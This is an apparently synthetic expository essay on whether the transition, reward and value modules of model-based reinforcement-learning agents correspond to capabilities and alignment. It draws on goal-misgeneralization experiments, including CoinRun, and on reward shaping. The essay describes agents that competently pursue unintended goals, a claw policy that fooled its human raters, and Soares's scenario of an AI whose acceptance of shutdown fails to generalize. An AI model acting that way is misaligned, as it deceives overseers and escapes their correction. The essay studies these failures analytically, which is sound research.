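# Do the transition, reward and value modules of a model-based agent correspond to its capabilities and its alignment?

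## Model-based agents and the claim that capabilities outgeneralize alignment

A model-based agent is a program that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. It contains a learned model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, a learned component that scores the predicted situations, and a search procedure that looks for the course of action with the best score. Engineers build such agents to play games and to control real and simulated robots. These agents use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards rather than labelled examples of correct behaviour.

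Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI distinguish a system's capabilities, which are what it is able to bring about, from its alignment, which is the degree to which it aims at what its designers want. This distinction looks a lot like the one between the first two components. Some of these researchers predict that as AI grows stronger, its capabilities will carry over to new situations but its alignment will not. Model-based agents seem like a good place to check this prediction, since they keep knowledge of the world and scores for outcomes in separate pieces of software. But the check is only as good as the match between those pieces and the concepts of capabilities and alignment, and that match is less obvious than it seems.

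### The parts of the agent

Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives the standard definition, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. A state describes the situation at one moment. At each step the agent takes an action, the transition function gives the probability of every possible next state, and the reward function returns a single number. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

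The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Barto notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1, and that discounting is the mathematically simplest way to handle a task with no fixed end. If every attempt ends after finitely many steps, designers can set γ to 1.

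A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on, if it keeps to a given policy:

v(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over chance events, and r₀ is the reward for the next action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as a measure of immediate performance and value as a measure of long-run performance. An effective agent chooses actions by their value. A state with no reward can still have a high value if a high-reward state is one step away.

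These quantities are properties of the environment and the policy, and an agent usually has only estimates of them. Its transition model estimates the transition function by predicting the next state from a state and an action. Its reward model estimates the immediate reward, and its value function estimates the long-run total reward. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that learned value estimates do not necessarily converge to the true values.

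Model-free agents have no transition model and improve their policy or value estimates by trial and error. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a "world model" at its core predicts the next state from the current state and an action, but different research communities use the phrase differently. Some textbooks also include reward prediction in the "model". Comparing an agent's knowledge with its goals requires separating reward prediction from next-state prediction.

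The remaining part is the planner, the procedure that uses the models to compare courses of action and choose one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains planning through an agent called PlaNet. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) built PlaNet to control simulated bodies, such as a walking robot, from camera images alone, and describe it in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. PlaNet chooses each action as follows.

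1. An encoder, a learned network, turns the images and actions so far into an estimate of the current state. The state is a compact string of numbers, with no picture in it.
2. The planner draws many candidate sequences of actions, covering a fixed number of steps ahead, from a broad bell curve.
3. For each candidate, the transition model predicts the states that would follow, and the reward model predicts the reward in each of them. The planner adds up the rewards.
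4. The planner keeps the best-scoring candidates, fits the bell curve to them, and draws again. It repeats this for a set number of rounds.
5. The agent performs the first action of the resulting plan, takes in the next image and begins again from a broad bell curve.

The loop evaluates thousands of action sequences at every time step. PlaNet also learns a model that predicts images, but only because images provide a rich training signal; the planner never generates them. PlaNet has no separate policy network or value function. Its policy is the planning procedure applied to the learned models. The planner adds up rewards only as far as its horizon, so nothing beyond the horizon affects its choice. Other model-based agents score their plans with a learned value function, a variant that Ngo and colleagues mention in an endnote.

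### A courier at a junction

An invented example puts numbers on these definitions. A delivery robot, the courier, stands at a junction J with a parcel. A bridge leads from J to the north gate N in one step. A road leads to the south gate G in two steps, through a waypoint M. Entering either gate pays 10 and ends the trip, reaching M pays nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. The two routes are then worth:

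- bridge: 10
- road: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The courier should take the bridge. Reaching waypoint M gives no reward, but M has a value of 10 because the gate is one step further on. The value of J depends on the policy. It is 10 for a courier that takes the bridge and 9 for one that always takes the road.

If the courier has learned everything correctly, its components contain the following.

| Component | Contents |
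|---|---|
| Transition model | The bridge leads from J to N; the road leads from J to M, and from M to G |
| Reward model | Entering N pays 10; entering G pays 10; reaching M pays 0 |
| Value function | At J, the bridge is worth 10 and the road 9 |
| Planner | Work out the total for each route and take the higher |

The planner needs the transition model and the reward model to calculate 10 and 9. If it had the value function, it could look up both numbers without making the prediction.

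### The sharp left turn

The best-known statement of the prediction that capabilities will generalize further than alignment is Nate Soares's essay *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022). Soares expects that at some point a team will train an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He argues that at the same time the system's alignment will prove shallow and fail to generalize, and he calls this moment a "sharp left turn". Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had stated the thesis earlier in *AGI Ruin* (2022): "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

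The last clause of that line is a condition, so the thesis makes no claim about systems whose skills stay close to their training. Soares expects such systems to look better and better on measures of alignment. He then imagines a company that trains its AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. It also answers moral questions well. After the turn, when its skills extend far beyond this training, the training that made it accept shutdown stops working. The training that kept it from convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for almost anything.

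In Soares's essay, "alignment" includes pursuing the intended objective, submitting to shutdown and keeping side effects small. It does not include knowing what people value. Soares says in advance that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence either way, because a system can know what its designers wanted without being motivated to act on it.

Soares argues that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". Training tends to draw systems into it from many different starting points, because they can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different tasks. But the well has a free parameter, which is "what the AGI is optimizing for", so two equally capable systems could pursue quite different ends. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work.) Soares sees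 no comparable well that draws a system's objectives towards those of its designers. Yudkowsky points to a similar asymmetry, that contact with reality corrects a wrong belief but not a wrong utility function, which is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better.

Whether the asymmetry holds is disputed. Soares describes a general-purpose ability to get things done, with a separate place for the objective. He doesn't tie either to any component of a trained system, but a reader who has just looked at PlaNet will probably see the transition model as part of the general-purpose ability and the reward model as the place for the objective.

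### Failing with and without competence

To test the thesis, experimenters need to tell failures of capability from failures of alignment. Both show up off-distribution, in situations unlike those the agent trained on. Ngo and colleagues informally define capability misgeneralization as the policy acting incompetently in a new situation, and goal misgeneralization as the policy competently advancing an unintended high-level goal.

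In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shares the world with an expert bot that knows the order, and it learns to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around the obstacles as skilfully as before but kept following the bot, even though it could observe the negative rewards it received.

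The agent that competently followed the anti-expert did worse than an incompetent agent would have. It ended with a reward far below zero, while an agent that does nothing or moves at random in this world usually ends with 0 or 1. The reward signal was not at fault, because it had only ever rewarded the correct order.

In everyday talk, the "goal" of the agent in the sphere experiment could mean any of three things: the intended objective, which is what the designers want; the reward signal, which is what they give the agent in training; or what the agent has come to pursue, which in this case was following its partner. In goal misgeneralization, the agent can come to pursue something else even when the reward signal matches the intended objective perfectly.

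Shah and colleagues concede that it is "quite challenging" to define a capability in a neural network. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with only a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in a new setting, a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour does not fit that goal and does fit some other goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

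*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization statistically, by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through an environment. On the "agent" explanation, the path comes from something that pursues a reward function, and its probability is an average over many possible reward functions. On the "device" explanation, the path comes from a fixed rule with no aim, and its probability is an average over many such rules. A policy counts as goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment but the agent explanation still makes its paths more probable than the device explanation does.

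Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on a grid small enough for the whole calculation. The method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably walked to where the goal had been during training. It assigned 0.07 to a policy that had memorized a single route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. The test works as it should on a grid, but in larger environments the calculation soon becomes intractable, as they acknowledge, and someone has to decide beforehand which reward functions are plausible. Their definition also doesn't require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal, a condition Shah and colleagues added to exclude agents that fail because they lack skill.

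More recent work uses the same concept and studies which goal an agent ends up with. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts trained agents in new environments that contain two objects. It counts how often each agent chooses one object over the other, and examines how well the agent's training history predicts that preference.

The courier can fail in both ways. Suppose its designers want the parcel to reach a customer who, during training, could be found behind either gate. If a flood then carries the bridge away, the courier's transition model still predicts that the bridge leads to N, so the courier heads for the river and gets no further, which is capability misgeneralization. If instead the bridge is still standing but the customer can be found only behind the south gate, the reward model still assigns 10 to entering N, so the courier crosses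 the bridge successfully and leaves the parcel where nobody will collect it. This is goal misgeneralization, because the courier could have taken the road to G, which meets the condition that Shah and colleagues added.

### The simple mapping

In the courier's two mishaps, each kind of failure comes from a different module. The planner finds the road, worth 9, once the transition model is corrected after the flood or the reward model is corrected after the customer has moved. Generalizing from these cases gives what we can call the simple mapping, in which the transition model holds the agent's capabilities and the reward model or value function holds its alignment.

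Langosco and colleagues come close to stating this correspondence. They write that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction between capabilities and goals, which "roughly correspond to understanding the environment dynamics and the reward function". Ngo and colleagues similarly reason that, for an agent with learned transition and reward models, a better transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization but could worsen goal misgeneralization if the reward model is biased. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, which is not about alignment, describes an agent's model as representing its "understanding of the environment".

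Matching a model-based agent's modules to its capabilities and alignment is appealing because an engineer can take the reward model out of PlaNet and feed it any state, whereas nobody can open a large neural network and point to its goals. The engineer can also grade the modules separately, comparing the transition model's predictions with what actually happens next and the reward model's scores with the ones the designers would give. Doing this on both familiar and unfamiliar states seems to make the sharp-left-turn thesis testable. If the thesis is right, the reward model's grades should fall further off-distribution than the transition model's.

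The modules also seem to be separable in practice. According to Hafner and colleagues, one advantage of planning with learned models is that the dynamics "can be independent of any specific task" and so may transfer to other tasks in the same environment. If the courier keeps its map but gets a new table of payments, it will deliver somewhere else with the same skill, so the table acts as Soares's free parameter.

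There is also theoretical support for the capabilities half of the mapping. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that no agent can generalize to long-horizon tasks without learning a world model, whether or not its designers built one in, and that "the fidelity of the model bounds the agent's capabilities". If that is right, the accuracy of the transition model limits what the agent can do and is more than a convenient proxy for capability.

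This support is weaker than it looks, though. Langosco and colleagues qualified their sentence about dynamics and reward with "roughly". It is an informal explanation of the two concepts, and their experiments do not test it. The agents in their main experiments, including the well-known one that ran past a coin to the end of the level, had a policy and a value function but no transition model or reward model. The paper's formal definition, like that of Shah and colleagues, refers only to behaviour.

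The theoretical result shows that a competent agent must have an accurate model. It does not show that an agent with an accurate model must be competent, and there is good reason to doubt that, because competence also depends on the agent's planner. Suppose the courier has flawless models but a planner that looks only one step ahead. While the bridge stands, the planner calculates a reward of 10 for the bridge and 0 for the road, so the courier chooses correctly. After the flood, the bridge leads nowhere and the road leads to M, which gives no reward. The planner now calculates 0 for both, so the courier has no reason to set out. It fails through incompetence, even though neither of its models contains an error.

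The other half of the mapping is doubtful for a different reason. It treats the reward model and the value function as two places where the same thing might be stored, but they store different things. The courier's reward model contains the number 10 for the south gate, which specifies what counts as success. Its value function contains the number 9 for the road, which depends on the reward at the gate, the discount factor, the gate being two steps away, and the assumption that the courier will carry on once it reaches M. If the 9 is wrong, an engineer who sees only that number cannot tell whether the courier is mistaken about the road or wants the wrong thing.

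## Value functions combine knowledge with objectives

For any agent that follows a fixed policy, an equation shows how dynamics, reward and later behaviour combine into a value, such as the courier's 9 for the road.

### The value equation

The value of a state is the reward that the agent expects from its next action, plus the discounted value of the state it will then be in. Textbooks call this relation the Bellman equation. For all states at once it reads:

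V = R + γPV

V is a list of values, one for each state. R is a list of the rewards that the agent expects from its next action in each state. P is a table of probabilities, in which the entry in row s and column s′ is the chance that an agent now in s will be in s′ one step later if it follows its policy. Moving γPV to the left gives (I − γP)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. Solving for V gives:

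V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

The inverse stands for a sum, I + γP + γ²P² + …, so the equation amounts to:

V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + …

Each further multiplication by P moves the calculation one step further ahead, and each further multiplication by γ discounts the rewards at that step. For a courier that always takes the road, R is 0 at J, because reaching M earns no reward, and 10 at M, because the next action leads through the south gate. The trip then ends, so the sum at J is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

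The agent's own behaviour enters through P, each entry of which is a sum over actions:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) T(s′|s, a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and T is the transition function. Like P, R depends on both the policy and the dynamics. The reward that the courier can expect at J depends on which route it will take and on whether that route leads to a gate. If r lists the rewards for entering each state, with 10 for N, 10 for G and 0 for M, then R = Pr. Only r is independent of the dynamics and the policy, and r appears in the value function only after being multiplied by both.

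### The flood and the desk change

Suppose one of two things happens after the courier has learned its values.

- **The flood.** High water weakens the bridge without carrying it away, and it now holds only half the time. When it gives way, the trip ends without payment.
- **The desk change.** The bridge is sound, but the designers have less use for parcels at the north gate, and the desk there pays 5 instead of 10.

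The bridge is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 after the flood and 1 × 5 = 5 after the desk change. The road is worth 9 throughout, and the courier's old value table still lists 10 for the bridge and 9 for the road.

A courier that looks up its table instead of planning again will take the bridge in both cases and earn 5 on average, when the road would have earned it 9. On the simple mapping, the error after the flood is a capability failure, because the courier is mistaken about the bridge. The error after the desk change is an alignment failure, because the courier still pursues a delivery that its designers now value less. But the same table entry is wrong by 5 in both cases, so we can't tell from the value error whether the courier's knowledge or its objective failed.

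More experience doesn't recover the lost information. A model-free agent corrects a stored value by comparing it with what follows. After the desk change, every crossing yields 5 less than the stored value of 10, whereas after the flood, half the crossings yield 10 less and the other half match it. An engineer who watched individual trips could distinguish the two changes, but the table stores only a running average, which moves from 10 towards 5 in both cases.

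The drift may also stop early. If each crossing moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the observed reward, three crossings after the desk change bring it down to about 8.6. The road's estimate is now higher, so a courier that always takes the route with the higher estimate will never use the bridge again. Its estimate for the bridge stays 3.6 too high permanently, but this does no harm, so the size of a value error is a poor guide to how badly the agent will do.

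A courier that plans with separate transition and reward models has less to correct than one that stores a value function, because each change affects only one of the two models. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive representations* that when a route closes or a reward changes, an agent's model usually changes only locally. A stored value function has to change in every state from which the agent might have gone that way.

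### Storing visits and rewards separately

An agent can keep the convenience of stored values and still hold the two ingredients apart. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which describes a state by the states that the agent can expect to visit from there. It comes from regrouping the terms of the value equation:

V = Mr, where M = (I − γP)⁻¹P

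The entry of M in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s. A visit on the next step counts as 1, one on the step after that as γ, then γ², and so on. Some definitions also include the starting state. The version here, which Carvalho and colleagues use, counts only arrivals, which suits a courier that is paid on entering a gate.

A courier that takes the bridge can expect one visit to N. A courier that takes the road can expect one visit to M and 0.9 visits to G. Multiplying these counts by the payments gives the familiar 10 and 9, and the two shifts no longer look alike:

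| | Discounted visits to N by the bridge | Payment at N | Value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| After the flood | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| After the desk change | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Counting visits to every single state is hopeless in a large environment. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore count features instead, such as whether the agent has just picked up an object of a certain kind. They write the reward for a step as a weighted sum of its features, φ·w. The successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The value of the action is then:

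Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w

If the rewards change, the agent needs only new weights w to re-evaluate every policy it has learned. Barreto and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that moved through four rooms and collected objects of three classes. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps, across 250 tasks. The agent's average return was more than double that of a competing method that also reused old policies.

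This looks like the right repair to the simple mapping for someone who wants to test the sharp-left-turn thesis, but whether it works depends on the features. The successor features would represent knowledge and the weights would represent the objective, so an experimenter could grade each separately. However, a feature can be the reward itself. If the courier's only feature is "payment received", its weight is always 1, and the desk change shows up as a fall in the successor feature from 10 to 5. The successor features, which were supposed to contain only knowledge, then contain the objective too. The weights can also contain facts about the world, as reward models can. Barreto and colleagues remark that a weight may reflect how available a feature is as well as how desirable it is.

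### Visit counts carry traces of old goals

Even with well-chosen features, the visit counts belong to one particular policy, and the agent acquired that policy while it pursued an earlier goal.

The courier runs into this problem if it can also turn back from M to J. Suppose that it learned its visit counts when only the north gate had a reward. If it strayed onto the road then, it would turn back at M and cross the bridge, so its counts for choosing the road are 1 visit to M, 0.9 to J, 0.81 to N and none to G. Now the south gate is worth 10 and the north gate 5, and the designers give the courier the correct new weights. It calculates 5 for the bridge and 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 for the road, so it takes the bridge and misses the 9 it could now get by taking the road. It makes this mistake even though its weights are correct, the map has not changed, and its counts are accurate for the old policy.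 A planner that looked two steps ahead with the same map would find the 9 immediately.

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) observed this kind of failure in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They moved the goal from corner to corner of a ten-by-ten grid without changing the grid itself. An agent that used successor features and made a constant 30% of its moves at random learned the way to the first corner. After the goal moved, it wandered until each attempt ended at the 200-step limit. When the researchers made the agent explore at random again after each change, it averaged about 35 steps per attempt, compared with about 99 for an agent that learned its values directly. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that successor features do not transfer between optimal policies and can only provide a starting point in the search for a new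 policy.

Recomputing the counts from an accurate transition model does not remove the dependence on policy. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, compared several designs in simulated mazes modelled on classic experiments with rats:

- An agent with stored visit counts found its way to a newly placed reward without further practice. When a barrier blocked its usual path, it corrected the counts only for the place beside the barrier, and from the start it still headed for the blocked path.
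- An agent that recalculated its counts from a one-step transition model solved the detour as well. But when a larger reward appeared in a part of the maze that its old policy avoided, it kept going to the smaller one, because it had recalculated the counts for the old policy.
- An agent that replayed past steps between decisions, and updated its counts as if it would choose the best action under the new rewards, solved all three tasks.

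The design that solved every task did so by using the current rewards to compute the visit counts. This makes the agent perform better, but it also makes its knowledge harder to separate from its objectives, because the visit counts now change whenever its goal changes.

Another remedy, from Barreto and colleagues, is to keep a library of old policies, evaluate each under the new weights, and take the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. They prove a limit on how much an agent can lose this way. The limit grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has already learned a policy, so the guarantee is strong only for goals that resemble old ones. For the desk change, where a single weight moves by 5 and γ is 0.9, the limit is 100, although no trip can yield more than 10.

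These methods were also designed for a narrower purpose than diagnosis. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the successor-feature framework's assumption that tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards. The flood breaks that assumption because it changes the dynamics. The factored value function can express the difference between the flood and the desk change, but the difference appears only after the agent learns new visit counts.

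### Why a transition model can know more than a value function

An agent's value function may do much worse than its transition model in unfamiliar situations, even when nothing is wrong with the objective. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect this gap, which would count as a failure of alignment under the simple mapping.

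They compare learned models with experience replay, in which an agent stores the steps it has taken and repeatedly trains its value function on them. In their example, an agent has used a fallen tree to cross a stream and reach food. On another occasion, it pushed over a decaying tree and gained nothing. Now it sees a decaying tree beside a stream, with food on the other side. A transition model that has learned what pushing does to trees can predict that pushing this one would make a bridge. Replaying the stored steps would not teach a value function to rate the push highly, because none of them leads from a push to a crossing.

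Young and colleagues prove a version of this intuition for deterministic worlds. In their setup, an agent has a set of possible worlds, a fixed reward function and a record of observed steps, which it uses to narrow down the possible value functions. One method keeps every value function that satisfies the Bellman equation on the recorded steps. The other first discards the worlds that contradict the record, then keeps only the value functions that are correct in at least one remaining world. The second method never leaves more candidates than the first, and sometimes leaves fewer.

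The proof uses a world with a countdown and two switches. One action flips the left switch, another flips the right switch, and a third does nothing. The agent earns 1 only if both switches are on at the end. An agent that knows the switches work independently can identify the dynamics, and therefore the correct values, from six recorded steps. The same six steps also fit a value function that gives 0 to every state before the last step, as if the agent could do nothing to earn the reward. Since the reward function is the same for every candidate, an agent with this value function is wrong only about what its actions can achieve.

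The same effect appeared with neural networks in three-by-three mazes, where each step gave a reward of −1 until the agent reached the goal. The researchers gave every agent complete data on mazes with one wall, and varying amounts of data on mazes with two. One agent trained its value function on replayed steps. Two others trained theirs on steps that a learned model generated, one or ten at a time. An agent failed if, in at least one cell, it preferred a wrong move after most of its 30 training runs.

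| Data from the two-wall mazes | Replay | One-step model | Ten-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Only steps along the path to the goal | failed | succeeded | succeeded |
| Only steps from the cell furthest from the goal | failed | failed | succeeded |
| None | failed | failed | failed |

Even in the bottom row, the models may have contained useful knowledge. The simulations could start only from recorded states, so they never entered a two-wall maze. Young and colleagues point out that planning with the model at the moment of choice would have helped there. An agent can therefore have a good transition model and a poor value function simply because training never transferred the model's knowledge to the value function.

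A model does not give an advantage in every environment. Under the theorem, it gives none when any action in any state might lead to any other state, because observing one step then provides no information about the others. In an open grid where the network had to memorize every step separately, replay beat the learned model by a margin that grew with the size of the grid. A gap between the two modules is therefore most likely to be a gap in knowledge when the environment has regularities that the model can learn, as most environments of interest do.

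One of their experiments is also evidence against grading a model's rewards by accuracy. In the game PanFlute, the agent earns reward only when it activates the ends of several pipes at once. Some agents with a learned model outperformed an agent with a perfect one. The learned models wrongly predicted some reward when most of the pipe ends were active, and Young and colleagues attribute the better performance largely to this error, because it rewarded partial progress. Grading by accuracy would have penalized the predictions that helped the agent earn more true reward.

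### CoinRun and its two proxies

The courier uses its value table to choose actions, but in many agents a separate component chooses them. In an actor-critic agent, that component is the actor, or policy, and the critic is a value function that helps train it. In their best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic had learned different things.

The experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward, of 10, for reaching a coin. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level as competently as before. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly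 reduced the problem.

To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its output for images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The critic gave much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's values were highest just before the wall, so an actor following them would have stopped there or come back. Instead the actor kept moving right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value reaching the wall, although the reward had always been for the coin. They describe the actor's objective as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

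Either the actor or the critic could represent the agent's goal. One reason to choose the actor is that it alone determines where the agent goes, and deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues define the behavioural objective as the reward that the agent appears to optimize, and on that definition the goal is to move right. The critic is a candidate because it scores situations, and the simple mapping places alignment in the value function. A planner that used this critic to score its plans would probably head for the wall and stay there.

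However, the critic's apparent preference for the wall may be a mistaken prediction. In every training level the wall had a coin beside it, so a high value there correctly predicted 10 points. In the test levels, the critic may be predicting a coin that isn't there, which is a mistake about the world, like the courier's mistake about the weakened bridge. Or it may have attached the reward to the wall itself, which is closer to a wrong objective. The critic outputs only a single number, which either error could produce. The success of the 2% of varied levels doesn't show which error it made, because such levels would correct both.

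The coin's lack of effect is also ambiguous. A critic estimates the reward that this actor will collect, and this actor usually runs past coins in the middle of a level. Even a critic that represented coins perfectly and predicted the actor's behavior accurately would give little weight to a coin the actor was going to miss. This explanation is unlikely, because the critic was not trained on such levels. But a low value for a coin is not by itself evidence that the critic has the wrong objective, and in this agent the critic played no part in choosing where the actor went.

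## Reward models and what they leave out of alignment

The output of CoinRun's critic combined the reward, the layout of the level and the agent's later behaviour, so nobody could tell which of the three it got wrong. A reward model scores only a single step. Its correct score for entering the north gate stays at 10 however often the bridge fails and whichever route the courier prefers. If any one module of a model-based agent corresponds to its alignment, it is most likely the reward model.

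### Accurate and misaligned

Training a reward model involves three reward functions: the intended objective, the training signal, and the learned reward, which is what the reward model outputs. Training pushes the learned reward towards the signal because designers can't train on the intended objective directly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers replace the intended objective with a proxy built from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or programs that check the output.

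The error in the learned reward therefore has two parts:

learned − intended = (learned − signal) + (signal − intended)

When the learned reward differs from the signal, the agent has made a prediction error, because it has failed to learn a fact about which outcomes are rewarded. The signal can also differ from the intended objective. That is a specification error made by the designers, and the agent can't remove it by learning from the signal.

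Suppose the designers now value a parcel at the north gate at only 5, but nobody has told the desk, which still pays 10. A reward model that outputs 10 for entering N has zero prediction error when graded against the payment records. But it leads the courier to take the bridge, which is worth 5 to the designers, instead of a road worth 9. A model that output 5 would have predicted the payments less accurately but served the designers better.

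Ngo and colleagues describe a real case of specification error. Human supervisors were training a simulated claw to grab a ball, but the policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball. This looked like a successful grasp, so the supervisors rewarded it. A reward model could have predicted their ratings perfectly and still have scored failed grasps as successes.

Prediction error has several causes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides a trained model's shortfall on its specified objective into approximation error (the network cannot represent the best function), estimation error (the training data are finite and unrepresentative) and optimization error (training stops short of the best fit). Misspecification is separate and would remain if all three were zero. Estimation error matters most off-distribution, because many functions that fit the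 training data equally well disagree elsewhere.

Part of what looks like misalignment inside a reward model is mistaken prediction of the reward signal, which complicates the simple mapping. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the CoinRun experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization, which it separates from goal misspecification. But a reward model that assigned 10 to the wall instead of the coin would be making a prediction error, since the signal only ever rewarded the coin. In a single deployment this distinction makes no practical difference, because the planner will pursue the wall just as competently either way. It does matter for the sharp-left-turn thesis, because Yudkowsky's asymmetry rests on the claim that reality corrects beliefs but not objectives. As long as the signal keeps arriving, it can correct a false belief about what is rewarded, but it never corrects an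 error in how the reward was specified.

Grading a reward model on ordinary data can also miss errors that a planner will find. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a learned reward as a mixture:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the true acceptability of an answer, s is a spurious feature that raters happened to reward, and α measures how well the reward is aligned. Optimizing r favours answers with a high s as well as a high q. The paper gives a small example where training on such a reward lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive before training. A planner like PlaNet's, which searches for the best-scoring plan, is good at finding plans that its reward model overrates.

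### Different rewards, same behaviour

Grading a reward model also presupposes that there is one right answer to grade it against. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that there are infinitely many. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state, with 0 for states where the task ends. Then change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a as follows:

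R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, and it never changes which policies are optimal. The agent gains Φ, discounted, when it arrives at a state, and loses Φ when it leaves. Over a whole trip these gains and losses cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every route. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, unless one knows more about the environment, no other change is guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

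Engineers use shaping to speed up learning, by choosing a potential that is higher in more promising states. The most informative potential is the optimal value function itself. For the courier it is 10 at J and 10 at M, and the rewards become:

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| J to N by the bridge | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| J to M by the road | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
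| M to G | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

The bridge is now worth 0 and the road −1, instead of 10 and 9. The courier makes the same choice as before, and it no longer needs to plan, because the better action has the higher immediate reward. An engineer who compared the two reward functions step by step would find large errors in the reward model, even though it produces perfect behaviour.

The same information could have gone into the value module instead. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives the plain rewards but starts with the potential included in its action values. For a broad class of policies, the two learners' behavior is indistinguishable.

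Shaping is only one source of ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. Data on optimal behaviour alone cannot distinguish between reward functions that make the same actions optimal. Noisy human comparisons between all possible fragments of behaviour determine the reward for every step that can occur, but place no constraint on the reward for impossible steps.

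Another ambiguity arises when an action has several possible results. If the bridge holds half the time during training, crossing it gives an average reward of 5 whether the agent gets 10 for reaching N and 0 for falling in the river, or 0 for reaching N and 10 for falling in. Each action has the same value under both rewards, so they lead to the same behaviour. Once engineers repair the bridge, crossing is worth 10 under the sensible reward and 0 under the perverse one.

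Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general result about moving a reward to a new environment. For any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward function gives exactly those numbers in the new environment and still gives every action the same value as the true reward in the old one. In the courier example, the flood makes it possible to fall in the river, a step with no counterpart in training. A reward model that happened to output 30 for that step would value the weakened bridge at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20. The result applies to rewards that depend on the next state. It shows that matching the true reward's values in the old environment doesn't guarantee matching them in the new one, but it doesn't show that a typical learning algorithm would settle on a reward function that fails this way.

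### A reward that contains a fact about the bridge

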